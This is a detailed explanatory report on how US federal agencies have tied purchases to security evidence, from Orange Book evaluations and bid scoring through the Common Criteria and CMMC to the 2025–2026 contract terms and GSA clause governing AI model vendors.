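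The evaluators got their access through the vendor's agreement with the NSA. A buyer, even one within the Defense Department, could claim only the documents listed in its own contract. An agency that wanted both an expert evaluation and the evidence behind it therefore had to contract for the evidence separately. Similarly, if a government body tested an AI model under an agreement with the developer, an agency that later bought the model would have no automatic claim to the test records.

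What an agency could do with a document also depended on its rights to the data. The Department of Defense covered rights to use, release or disclose data in a separate part of its acquisition regulations, and had a process for checking whether a vendor's restrictions were legitimate. An agency might have a test report and still need further rights to show it to an outside expert. Fowler describes a similar problem with formal models. If one organization developed a system and another maintained it, the government needed rights to the software tools behind the model, which required more text in the statement of work and another line on the CDRL. Without the tools, the maintainers could read the proofs but would have had trouble redoing them after a change.

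An agency could also use a method called deferred ordering, in which the contract gave it the right to obtain data that it might need later but had no specific requirement for when the contract was awarded. If an agency could not justify buying the design documents of a listed product, it could keep the option of ordering them later, for instance if somebody discovered a flaw.

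## How could security count in choosing the winning bid?

Most of the documents on a contract data list arrived after the agency had chosen its contractor. For security to affect the choice, the agency had to ask about it in the solicitation and score the answers. The National Computer Security Center meant to explain how in *How to Evaluate a Bidder's Proposal Document*, the fourth volume of its series, but probably never published that volume.

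### The missing fourth volume

In December 1992 the National Computer Security Center listed the fourth volume as a draft and expected to publish it in 1993. It was still a draft when the third volume came out in February 1994. That August an NSA order list, the INFOSEC Awareness Division's *COMPUSEC Documents* (1994), offered free copies of the first three volumes and did not mention a fourth. The Center's online catalogue, which survives as *rainbow books README*, gives the fourth volume's publication date as "TBA". The catalogue also lists a document dated 1 March 1995, so the fourth volume was more than a year late by then. Online archives of the series hold only the first three volumes.

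The National Computer Security Center also changed its description of the volume. In 1992 it promised a guide, also useful to contractors, for evaluating proposals. By 1994 it was describing the volume as guidance on writing a request for proposals. Much of the method survives in the other volumes and in similar guidance from other agencies, but the Center's scoring scale does not.

### Who judged the bids

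An agency first wrote a source selection plan, which created an evaluation board and set the award criteria and scoring method. The board typically had separate teams for technical, management and cost questions. The Center expected the agency's security manager to write the security parts of the plan and chair a security panel within the technical team.

The proposal evaluation guide, a more detailed document, contained the standards that the panel would apply to each bid. Some security standards went to the management team instead, such as whether a bidder had described how it would comply with the Defense Department's industrial security manual. Defense buyers still start with a plan, which comes before the request for proposals in the U.S. Army's *Army Source Selection Supplement* (2024).

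If officials left security out of the evaluation guide, fixing the omission after award could cost the agency extra. The Center also said that security technology was "often an eliminator in competition". It wanted the program manager to attend the debriefing after award and explain the security strengths and weaknesses that evaluators had found in the bids.

### What bidders had to explain

Howard Johnson left section M, the factors for choosing a winner, to the missing volume. But he wrote long instructions to bidders for section L in the second volume of the National Computer Security Center's series. Bidders had to name the commercial products they proposed, or explain why they had chosen none. If they proposed a product from the Evaluated Products List, they had to identify the existing tests, analyses and documents for it that they would use in the contract. If such evidence was unavailable,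 or they did not intend to use it, they had to say why.

Every bidder described its test plan and its approach to controlling changes. For the higher classes, Johnson asked for finished work as well as plans. A B2 bidder supplied the descriptive top-level specification with its proposal, and an A1 bidder also supplied a formal top-level specification. A company that had never built such a system would have had to do a lot of engineering before knowing whether it would win, while the vendor of an evaluated product already had the documents.

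Johnson warned that secure systems had "notoriously high" cost, schedule and technical risk because bidders easily misunderstood what the Orange Book demanded. In the management questions, he asked bidders where their plans could go wrong, how bad the worst deviation could be and how they would recover. Bidders also described problems on earlier projects and listed the cost of every security item separately so that evaluators could see it.

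Sections L and M did not become part of the contract, so an agency that liked a bidder's test plan had to make sure the contract required it. Otherwise the agency would have rewarded a promise it could not easily enforce.

### Points that a bidder could gain but not lose

Johnson suggested that agencies could also include optional requirements. A bidder would earn points for a solution the evaluators accepted, with no penalty for ignoring the requirement or offering an unacceptable solution. The solicitation could even let bidders propose their own optional requirements and earn points for those.

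This let an agency ask for evidence that few vendors could supply, without excluding the rest. A buyer of a C2 system could have listed a covert channel analysis as an optional item, although the Orange Book required one only at B2 and above. Other bidders were only partly protected, because a company that skipped the analysis lost no points but could still lose the contract to a rival that had gained some. Johnson also allowed evaluators to give points for an optional item "whether these requirements become part of the contract or not", so an agency could reward something it would never receive.

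He distinguished optional requirements from options, which were items the agency might buy later. Evaluators could score options as though they were mandatory. An agency unsure whether it would need detailed design documents could therefore have compared bidders' offers for them while the bidders were still competing.

An agency could also prefer a bid that offered an evaluated product because it carried less risk, even when the list had fewer than five suitable products and the agency could not require one. Johnson called the desire for lower risk and cost "normally a strong factor for source selection". The NSA had already tested evaluated products, so the agency was less likely to discover after award that one did not work as described. Johnson encouraged bidders to buy existing evidence from a product's developer for the same reason.

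### Scoring evidence fairly

Civilian agencies had their own guide for unclassified systems, *Computer Security Considerations in Federal Procurements* (Guttman, 1992), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued nine months before the Center's first volume and withdrew in 2003. It gave more practical advice on evaluation than the Center's surviving volumes. Guttman wrote that a bidder's claims about its security features might not be enough and that bidders should have to provide assurance. If security mattered, the evaluation criteria had to address it, because bidders studied the solicitation to find out what the government cared about most.

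Guttman warned that an agency could hardly change its evaluation plan after proposals arrived. If officials learned of a better kind of test from a proposal, they could not start scoring for it. She advised them to research the market beforehand and to put someone with extensive computer security expertise on the evaluation team.

She listed more than a dozen sources of assurance, from NSA evaluation and tests by independent laboratories to warranties and a vendor's own published claims. She considered none of them foolproof. A system that another agency had approved might be wrong for a different setting, because agencies weigh risks against local advantages when they approve a system. A vendor that certified its own product was not independent, but it put its reputation at stake and gave the agency a report to examine.

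Vendors did not have equal access to all of these, so an agency that demanded one kind of evidence could shut out companies that had no way to get it. Guttman proposed scoring the evidence instead, provided that a bidder could earn the maximum score using only methods equally open to everyone. Suppose an agency set aside 20 points for assurance and gave all 20 to a product on the Evaluated Products List. Under her rule, a bidder without a listed product had to be able to earn the same 20 points another way, perhaps with independent test results, design documents and a warranty. Without this alternative, bidders could have lost points because the NSA, which decided which products to evaluate, had not chosen theirs.

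Guttman also dealt with when the evidence had to exist. For products that had to meet a federal standard, such as one for encryption, she offered agencies three versions of a contract clause:

- **Delayed validation:** the bidder promises to submit the product for official testing after award, or on delivery if it has yet to build it.
- **Prior validation testing:** the product has been through official testing before the bid, but may not have passed in full.
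- **Prior validation:** the product has passed before the bid.

Under each version, the bidder agreed to correct any failure to meet the standard, normally within 12 months of award. If the bidder missed the deadline, the agency could treat it as a failure to deliver and claim the damages set in the contract. Delayed validation let new products compete, but the agency had to choose its contractor before seeing the results. Guttman told officials to minimize expensive tests during the competition because they deterred bidders and the government eventually paid for them through higher prices.

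### A later attempt at section M

The Defense Department later wrote the kind of text that Johnson had left out, in *Suggested Language to Incorporate System Security Engineering for Trusted Systems and Networks* (2014), for managers of major defense acquisitions. It mainly addresses sabotage through the supply chain, such as an adversary hiding malicious code in a component. It does not use the Orange Book's classes.

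Under section L, bidders explain how they identify and protect the functions a mission depends on, how security fits into their engineering and testing, and how they would prevent, detect and respond to tampering by suppliers. Under the four criteria in the suggested section M, evaluators judge how disciplined the bidder's security process is, how well it identifies and reduces risks, how closely it is tied to the rest of the engineering, and how far the bidder has built supply chain protection into its plans.

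These criteria reward a convincing description of a process. They set no minimum and require no test results, so a bidder with mediocre software could do well with a well-written proposal. The statement of work in the same document does require outside testing of the most critical functions, as well as a table comparing the planned and actual percentages of code that the contractor has analysed. But the agency gets these results only after it has picked the contractor. A buyer who wanted results to influence the choice would have to use section L to request figures from existing products and section M to explain how those figures would count.

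### How agencies choose today

Federal agencies can make evidence a condition of winning or let it compete with price. Suppose company A offers a system for $10 million with no outside test report, and company B offers a similar one for $11 million with a thorough report. What happens next depends on what the solicitation says:

| Method | How the agency decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail requirement for a report | Rejects any bid without one | B stays in and A is out |
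| Lowest price, technically acceptable, with no report required | Checks that each bid meets the minimum, then takes the cheapest | A wins and B's report earns nothing |
| Best-value tradeoff, with test evidence as a factor | Weighs the evidence against the price | B can win if the agency explains why the report is worth $1 million |

A pass/fail requirement is the strongest option, but it works only if the agency can say what an adequate report contains. Otherwise a thin report passes as easily as a good one. A tradeoff between evidence and price lets evaluators give credit for better evidence, but a low price can then outweigh weak evidence. An agency can combine the two by setting a minimum that every bidder must meet and giving extra credit above it.

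Congress has discouraged lowest-price awards for this kind of purchase. The defense authorization acts for fiscal years 2017 and 2019 limited them to cases where, among other conditions, an agency can state its minimum requirements clearly and would gain little from a bid that exceeded them. Congress also told agencies to avoid such awards where practicable in purchases that are mainly for information technology or cybersecurity services.

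Whatever method it uses, an agency may judge bids only on the factors in its solicitation. An agency that asked only about speed and accuracy could not reject an AI model because its developer had supplied no results on misuse. Evaluators may consider matters that a stated factor reasonably covers, so a factor called "security" might include attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Naming the evidence in the solicitation would be safer, since otherwise a losing bidder could argue that it had no reason to send any. In a tradeoff, the agency must also disclose the relative importance of the main factors, including whether the non-price factors together outweigh price.

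### What a losing bidder can challenge

A disappointed bidder can protest to the agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) or the Court of Federal Claims, but it must normally object to the terms of a solicitation before proposals are due. After an award, GAO reviews whether the evaluation was reasonable and followed the stated criteria, and whether any error hurt the protester's chances. It does not score the bids again, so evaluators have considerable freedom to judge technical evidence, provided they record their reasons.

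*Oracle America v. United States* (2019) shows that a security requirement can survive a legal challenge. The Defense Department wanted a single company to run its JEDI cloud computing program, worth up to $10 billion. One pass/fail criterion required bidders to have at least three existing data centers, 150 miles or more apart, authorized by FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services. Oracle conceded that it could not meet this requirement when proposals were due. The Court of Federal Claims found the department's justification for using a single contractor flawed, but it upheld the data center requirement. Oracle lost because its failure to meet that requirement would have kept it from winning even without the flaw. An appeals court affirmed the decision in 2020.

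Only two of the four bidders passed the department's initial criteria, so a requirement can stand even if it leaves very little competition. The department had to show that it needed the requirement, and it could point to an established government program with published standards. An agency that wanted safety evidence for an AI model would find it harder to justify choosing one particular test.

Agencies can also face protests for relaxing a requirement. In 2013 GAO upheld part of IBM's protest against the CIA's choice of Amazon for a cloud contract. One reason was that the CIA, after selecting Amazon, had let it narrow a promise to keep software free of viruses, without giving IBM the same chance. The Court of Federal Claims later sided with Amazon and stopped the CIA from reopening the competition. Even so, letting a vendor out of a safety term after it wins gives its rivals a reason to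 protest.

### The overhaul of the acquisition rules

The government is rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which contains most of the rules for choosing a bid. According to the National Law Review, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set out the process in May 2025. A council of procurement officials posted model texts online, and agencies had 30 days to adopt them as class deviations, which are authorised departures from the regulation. Formal rulemaking came later, with OMB announcing the first of three sets of proposed rules in June 2026 (OMB, 2026).

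Parts 12 and 15 matter most for AI. Part 12 covers commercial products and services, which include most AI models on general sale, and Part 15 covers negotiated purchases, in which agencies can use tradeoffs. The council proposed new versions of both on 18 September 2026 and took comments until 19 October. The law firm Wiley expects these two parts to affect contractors more than the rest of the September proposals (*FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, 2026). The changes reduce the requirements for commercial purchases and significantly revise the rules on communicating with bidders during a competition. The council has given no date for final rules, but nearly all agencies already work under the model texts.

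With fewer standard requirements, officials who want safety evidence are more likely to have to add the request themselves. The rules on communication will affect whether evaluators can question a developer about a weak or confusing test report before they decide. But a statute requires agencies to judge bids only on stated factors, so the council cannot remove that duty by rewriting the regulation.

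The overhaul's aims could also make it harder for agencies to demand evidence. Kevin Rhodes, who heads federal procurement policy, said acquisition should be judged by faster delivery, stronger competition and better value. A test that takes three months and that only two developers can pass would slow delivery and limit competition, so an agency would have to justify it as better value.

The rules for protests may change as well. Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* describes a proposal on protests filed with the agency itself. In an independent review, the protester could receive redacted copies of the final technical evaluation and the selection decision, and could add new complaints based on them. Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* (2026) reports a 35-day target for agencies to handle such protests. A developer that lost because of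 its safety evidence could then see much of the evaluators' reasoning within weeks, and would look for any standard the solicitation had not mentioned.

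## Did tying purchases to security evidence work?

Tying purchases to security evidence worked for basic protections and mostly failed for strong ones. Between 1984 and 1998 the NSA completed 76 evaluations under the Orange Book, but only fifteen were at B2 or above, where the National Computer Security Center had expected the important work to be. Federal agencies eventually got C2 protections almost automatically, because most major vendors put their standard operating systems through a C2 evaluation. Few agencies bought anything stronger. Three later federal programs also tied purchases to security evidence, but the government has since narrowed one, withdrawn another and suspended part of the third.

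### How the NSA evaluated a product

A vendor had to show demand for its product before the NSA would study its security in detail, and the NSA could reject a sound product if too few people wanted it. Under the National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Product Evaluation Program Procedures* (1998), the vendor's proposal listed existing customers, forecast sales and estimated how many copies each agency would need. The NSA also checked the company's finances and accepted only companies incorporated in the United States.

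For a product aiming at C2 or B1, the process then had six stages:

1. **Technical assessment.** A small team took a quick look at the product and its documents and reported within three weeks. If the vendor needed help, the NSA typically assigned two evaluators as advisers or told the company to hire a consultant.
2. **Readiness review.** About five evaluators spent seven to ten days with the developers, sampling design documents, manuals and test plans. A vendor that was still not ready after a second review had to submit a new proposal.
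3. **Design analysis.** The vendor and the NSA signed an agreement, and the vendor trained the evaluation team for two to three weeks. The team then compared the design with each Orange Book requirement and wrote a report.
4. **First board review.** A board of senior evaluators judged whether the team understood the product and had a good enough test plan.
5. **Testing.** The team tested the product at the vendor's site and audited the way the vendor controlled changes.
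6. **Final board review.** The board made a recommendation, and NSA managers decided whether to list the product.

The vendor had to freeze the product's configuration from the date of the agreement. The NSA could end an evaluation if the vendor changed the product or caused a delay of 30 days. If the NSA had accepted the product because of a particular government contract, it could also end the evaluation if another company won that contract.

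If another agency asked the NSA for a vendor's proprietary documents, the vendor decided whether to release them. The NSA warned that its testing could not guarantee that a listed product had no flaws.

### Keeping a rating when the product changed

A rating covered only one version of a product, so each new version started out unevaluated. The NSA had too few evaluators to repeat the whole process for every release, so in June 1989 it introduced a shortcut for C2 and B1 products, according to the National Computer Security Center's *Rating Maintenance Phase Program Document Version 2* (1995). By 1998 the scheme was mandatory and covered every class from C2 to A1.

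Under this scheme the vendor did most of the work. NSA-trained analysts on the vendor's staff examined every change and recorded why it left the protections intact. The vendor summarized these changes in a report to the review board for each release it wanted listed. An NSA evaluator audited the records at least once per cycle. The vendor could keep its old rating this way but not earn a higher one, and the NSA could insist on a new evaluation if the changes were very large. The vendor also had to fix any mistake found in the original evaluation.

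### How long it took, and what came out

The NSA advised starting a full evaluation about eight months before a product went on sale. Evaluations for the highest ratings took far longer. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a defense data network, earned its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation.

Lipner counts the completed evaluations by class:

| Class | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
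|---|---|
| C1 | 1 |
| C2 | 32 |
| B1 | 28 |
| B2 | 6 |
| B3 | 5 |
| A1 | 4 |
| **Total** | **76** |

There were fewer products than evaluations, since some products went through more than once in successive versions.

Vendors had helped shape the Orange Book and thought they knew what it required, but the ratings soon surprised them. A draft had named IBM's RACF, a security add-on for mainframes, as a likely C2 product, but in 1984 it received the lower C1 rating. People at the time thought this was because RACF didn't clear old data from storage before the space was reused. IBM's engineers thought clearing it would slow the machine too much. A competing product did clear the data and got C2.

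Evaluators and vendors also disagreed about what the Orange Book meant, and argued about it in an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. A 1988 entry defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also asked for more design documents at the C2 and B1 levels than vendors thought the Orange Book required. The evaluators had the final say, so vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but went unused by the vendors' own developers. Lipner worked for a vendor during these years, and his account leans toward the vendors' side. But the evaluators had a fair reason for asking, since they could not understand the systems well enough to judge them without the documents.

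### "C2 by '92"

By the late 1980s the Center had rated few products, and it began promoting the slogan "C2 by '92". The deadline came from the *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection* (1987), issued by the NTISSC, a federal committee on telecommunications and computer security. The policy gave executive agencies and their contractors until July 1992 to provide C2 protection on shared systems that held classified or sensitive information some users were not authorized to see.

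Agencies did not have to buy a listed product, as long as the system provided C2 protection. They could also make exceptions where compliance would cost too much, be technically unsound or delay operations. The agency's own approving official granted the exception after writing down the reasons and the alternatives. The committee told agency heads to keep reducing the need for exceptions, but it set no penalty and did not require agencies to report how many they had made.

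Lipner thinks the mandate worked, in that more vendors sought evaluations and C2 became hard for a government buyer to avoid. But only 30 of the 76 evaluations were complete by the end of 1992, so an agency that wanted an evaluated product by the deadline had few to choose from. The busiest year was 1994, with 17 evaluations.

The NSA itself was slow to commit to buying evaluated products. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (V4)* included the question of whether the agency bought them. The answer was that the agency expected them to become the foundation of its own systems and was "developing policy towards that end".

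### The VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment, then a leading maker of minicomputers, built the best-known secure system that never went on sale. In 1981 it began planning a security kernel, a small core of software that checks every request for data, for its VAX computers. The company aimed for an A1 rating. It had a research prototype running by 1984 and began full tests with outside users in late 1989. To prevent tampering with the code, the developers kept their machine disconnected from the company's network, in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory.

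The tests went well, and the team believed that the kernel could earn an A1 rating. Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990. Lipner, the manager responsible, decided that it would lose money. The VAX model it ran on was by then slow and expensive compared with newer ones. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard local network, and potential customers complained. The kernel was also designed for time-sharing, while customers were moving to workstations. US export controls would have made the kernel hard to sell even to NATO allies.

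Some of Lipner's colleagues thought there were enough buyers, so the case for cancelling rests partly on his judgment. But other companies had similar trouble. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original SCOMP, the first system to earn an A1 rating, and never broke even on it. When Honeywell considered a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would expand the market by at most 5 percent over B3. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system, then gave it to a consulting firm instead of continuing to sell it.

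Honeywell had produced the strongest evidence the Orange Book required, and Digital was close to doing so. Agencies had said they wanted highly secure systems, but they did not buy enough of them to cover the cost.

### The Common Criteria

The NSA evaluated only American products, so European countries set up their own schemes and some vendors had to go through evaluation twice. In 1999 an international standard, the Common Criteria, replaced both the Orange Book and its European counterpart. The National Institute of Standards and Technology and the NSA set up the new US scheme together, and licensed commercial laboratories did the testing.

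At first, vendors still had to produce large amounts of design documentation. Then, in the late 1990s, independent researchers began publishing security holes in commercial software. According to Lipner, evaluated products turned out to withstand attacks no better than others. Members of the scheme eventually concluded that the detailed examinations brought no benefit, and replaced them with short lists of required features for each type of product and tests to check that those features worked. In 2014 the US scheme stated that broad evaluations of operating systems, the Orange Book's main focus, did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

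The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the narrower scheme in the United States, counted 81 evaluations in fiscal year 2024, more than the NSA completed in fifteen years under the Orange Book. Nearly half were of network devices, and 5 percent were of operating systems. A purchasing policy for national security systems helps sustain demand. The NSA also combines products from the scheme to protect classified data. Under its 2020 terms, a product tested by an American laboratory could not join the NSA's *Components List* until its evaluation was under way.

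This is the clearest later success in linking evidence to purchases. It covers a limited group of buyers who have to use the list, and the tests are short enough for vendors to complete, but buyers learn less about each product. A passing result means that certain features work as specified. The buyer still has to find out whether an attacker could get around them.

### The software attestation

In 2022 the Office of Management and Budget tried a much lighter requirement. Before using certain software, agencies had to get a signed statement from its producer about how securely it was developed. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency later provided a common form for these statements. The government did not need a staff of evaluators, but agencies had to rely on the producer's word.

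The Biden administration had also ordered officials to write the process into the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The Trump administration dropped that plan, as Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) recounts, and then withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) called the process "unproven and burdensome". He argued that it rewarded compliance over real investment in security, kept agencies from working out requirements suited to their own risks, and ignored insecure hardware.

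Vought, who directed the budget office, gave no figures for the cost of the attestation or its effect on security, so his memo doesn't show whether the forms had done any good. Agencies must still have a policy for checking the software they use, but each one decides what its policy requires. They may keep using the form, and they may write contracts that entitle them to a list of a product's software components on request. A vendor can now face different questions from every agency, or very few from some.

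### CMMC

The Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) applies to contractors' own networks, where they keep government information. It does not test the products they sell. At Level 2, a company that handles sensitive but unclassified data must have 110 security controls in place. Most of these requirements already existed, and CMMC was created to check that companies were meeting them.

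The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War (2025), began the first phase on 10 November 2025. For the first year, it relied mainly on companies assessing themselves. It planned to require many contractors to have a certificate from an independent assessor starting on 10 November 2026.

There were far too few assessors. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reported that 92 assessment organizations had authorization by December 2025. Experts interviewed in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) thought the department needed thousands. Infonaligy, a technology company, estimated in its blog post *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification* (2026) that the backlog was about 75,000 companies six months before the deadline. If that estimate is right, each of the 92 organizations would have had to certify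 about 820 more companies.

The GAO had warned that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials replied that leaders could issue waivers. The GAO answered that waivers would leave the shortage in place and, if they became common, could undermine the program.

On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the second phase and began a 60-day review (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). Self-assessments and the underlying duty to protect the data continued. The department then asked industry for comments. Five of its seven questions were about cost and administrative burden, by the count of Secureframe (2026), a company that sells compliance software. In late October the task force outlined short- and medium-term changes (Federal News Network, 2026, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*).

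The requirement still had some effect before it came into force. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* covers a survey in which most contractors who responded already had a Level 2 certificate or were still working toward one. An assessment firm ran the survey, so the respondents may be more interested in certification than contractors in general.

### Why the strong requirements failed

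The small market probably hurt the upper evaluation classes more than anything else did. Lipner concludes that the government bought too little to change how vendors built their products. The Center had expected commercial customers to want secrecy labels too, but by 1990 it was clear that they did not. Banks, for instance, worried more about someone altering their records than about someone reading them. Without those customers, vendors had to recover the cost of a B2 or A1 system from a few government sales.

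Slow development and evaluation made this worse, because a secure product was often out of date when it reached the market. An agency could then choose between an old system with a high rating and a newer, cheaper one without it. Developers complained that agencies asked for strong security in a solicitation and later waived or weakened the requirement. Nobody appears to have counted these exceptions, so it is hard to tell how common they were. Waivers may have resulted from the lack of suitable products more than they caused it, since an official who could find none had little choice.

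The criteria were also explicitly for standalone computers, as Marvin Schaefer, who contributed to the Orange Book, acknowledges in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* By the 1990s most buyers wanted networks. As late as the summer of 1996, the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT held only if the computer was not connected to anything and its floppy drives were disabled, and few offices can have used it that way.

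Some of the required protections also made systems hard to use. In an experiment with military messages, the Naval Research Laboratory found that a system built on the Orange Book's model of secrecy was almost unusable. Designers had to exempt certain programs from the rules to make such systems work, and those exemptions weakened the mathematical argument that the systems were secure.

A larger market would have funded more evaluations, but would not have made them better predictors of which products attackers could break into. If Lipner is right that evaluated products fared no better under attack, buyers under the early Common Criteria were paying for evidence that did not measure the security they cared about, which is a more serious failure than delay.

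### The case for C2

The best argument for the Orange Book is that the basic protections it required for a C2 rating are now common. Most major vendors sought that rating for their ordinary operating systems, and buyers who had never heard of the Evaluated Products List got the protections too.

Vendors might have added logins and access controls anyway, since any company with several people sharing a computer has reasons to want them. Lipner considers it an open question whether the Center made the difference. On the whole, he thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good because it drew researchers and vendors into work that customers never used. RACF is a small piece of evidence on the other side. IBM had decided against clearing old data because doing so would have reduced speed, and the evaluation gave buyers a public reason to prefer a competitor that did clear it.

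C2 also had an economic advantage over A1. A vendor could add C2 features to the product it sold to everyone, while an A1 system was usually a separate product with its own developers and a handful of customers.

### Products that change every few months

A frontier AI model would run into several of these problems sooner than an operating system did. An evaluation that starts eight months before release is impractical for a developer that releases a new model every few months. Freezing the product for that long would leave agencies with a model the developer had already replaced. Agencies would then have strong reasons to ask for exceptions, as they did in the 1990s.

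The NSA's shortcut for new versions would be hard to copy for AI models. It worked because an analyst could list the changes to a program and explain why each one was harmless. Further training can change billions of numbers in a model, too many for anyone to review one by one, so the developer would have to rerun its safety tests on the new version. Automated tests can be repeated quickly, which favors something like the short, fixed tests of today's Common Criteria. But a model could pass a fixed test and still fail against an attack that the test's designers had not anticipated.

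A shortage of qualified assessors would also recur if every new version needed an outside review. Self-attestation avoids the wait for an assessor, but the agency then has to rely on the company's own account. Test criteria could also become outdated. A test written for a model that answers questions may miss the risks of one that operates a computer by itself, much as the Orange Book missed the risks of networks.

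The VAX kernel's problem is easier for AI developers to avoid. Digital had to build and sell a separate system for customers who wanted high security. An AI developer could safety-test the same model it sells to everybody, so it would need to recover only the cost of the tests and any resulting fixes.

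## What do federal contracts already require of AI vendors?

As of December 2026, federal contracts mainly require AI vendors to protect the government's data and keep political bias out of their models. A few terms also concern safety, such as a duty to report changes that weaken a model's safeguards. Most of the detail is in a contract clause that the General Services Administration (GSA) introduced in the autumn. GSA based it on an executive order on bias and on memoranda in which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies what to ask vendors for.

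### The executive order and the OMB memoranda

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", in July 2025. It lets agencies buy only large language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second requires it to be politically neutral and bars its developer from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them. If a vendor breaks these terms and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of taking the model out of service.

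The order also limits what agencies should make vendors disclose. Vendors can be open about ideological judgments by disclosing a model's system prompt (its standing instructions), its specifications or its test results. The president told OMB to avoid, "where practicable", requiring model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or other sensitive technical data, but did not forbid such requests. Agencies can test how a model behaves without its weights, so the limit does not rule out most safety tests.

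OMB carried out the order in December 2025 with memorandum M-26-04. It told agencies to ask an LLM vendor for at least four things:

- the policy on acceptable use of the model
- a model, system or data card, in which the developer summarizes how it built and tested the model and what risks it found
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles

For some purchases, agencies should ask for more, such as bias test results and details of any changes other companies have made to the model.

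A system card can contain a lot of safety evidence, but OMB asked for system cards to help agencies guard against bias. The agency receives whatever the developer decided to publish. OMB wrote nothing as detailed as the data item descriptions of the 1990s, which specified what a vendor had to include in each report, so an agency would have little basis for rejecting a card that lacks detail.

Two earlier memoranda, from April 2025, cover AI more generally. M-25-21 is about how agencies use it. Its strictest rules are for "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects in writing and monitor it afterwards. If officials cannot see the code or data, they can send the system queries and observe its answers, or give the vendor test data and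 get the results back. An agency must stop any high-impact use that does not meet these requirements, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

This is more like accrediting a trusted system than choosing a winning bid. The agency needs evidence before it turns the system on, but by then it may already have signed the contract. The agency must also do the testing, and it has to use the contract to get the vendor's help.

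M-25-22 covers the purchase itself. It bars vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without the agency's consent. Agencies must protect themselves from dependence on one vendor, and their contracts for high-impact uses must let them meet the testing and monitoring rules of M-25-21. Neither memorandum applies to national security systems.

### Two drafts and a final clause

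GSA runs large contracts that other agencies can order from. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that GSA intended its AI clause for these governmentwide contracts, including the Federal Supply Schedule, a catalogue of commercial products and services at agreed prices. The clause can therefore apply to purchases across the government, although an agency that buys under its own contract does not have to use it.

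GSA released the first draft of the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March 2026 with a routine update to the Schedule, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The draft applied to contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", a term that GSA did not define and that, read literally, could have included a spam filter. Contractors objected in the Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

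In June, GSA published a second draft for comment in the Federal Register, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). This draft applied only where an LLM would process government data, with exceptions for LLMs embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors, and for uses incidental to the purchase. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the same trade association, by then renamed the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, asked GSA to define both exceptions more clearly.

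GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. It then issued the clause as a class deviation through a memo updated on 28 September, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), an article on the trade news site FedScoop. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and were required to use it from 19 October. They may also add it to existing contracts. GSA staff must follow class deviations instead of the published regulation, according to an April edition of the same memo, RGO-2026-01 (GSA, 2026). A formal rulemaking with another round of comments is still to come, so the text could change.

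The final clause covers chatbots, AI agents and other products in which an LLM is a material feature, including document and productivity tools. It does not cover a contractor that only uses AI internally. The main differences from the March draft are as follows:

| Term | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | LLMs, and products in which an LLM is a material feature |
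| Government benchmarks | Contractor must provide tools to run them | Contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools |
| Access to a successor model | Reasonable efforts to give 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one | The same |
| Weakened safeguards | Notice within seven days of identifying the change | The same |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
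| Decommissioning costs | All reasonable costs | Up to 25 percent of the affected order |
| Suppliers | Contractor answers for every provider of the AI system | Terms pass down to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Bias | Commercial efforts to follow the unbiased AI principles | Reasonable efforts toward accuracy and objectivity |

### Documents on request

Under the March draft, contractors had to give the government documentation on request. GSA listed system cards, the model's known biases and limitations, its performance metrics and an account of how it makes decisions. Agencies could also ask for anything else they needed to evaluate the system's risks or complete the impact assessment that M-25-21 requires.

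The draft limited all this to "existing commercial documentation or disclosures". A contractor had to produce what it or the developer already had, but not run new tests or write new reports. Bidders could price this more easily than the open-ended "as required" entries that Joan Fowler warned about in the 1990s. But if a developer had never tested whether its model would help with a weapon, the agency could not use this term to require the test.

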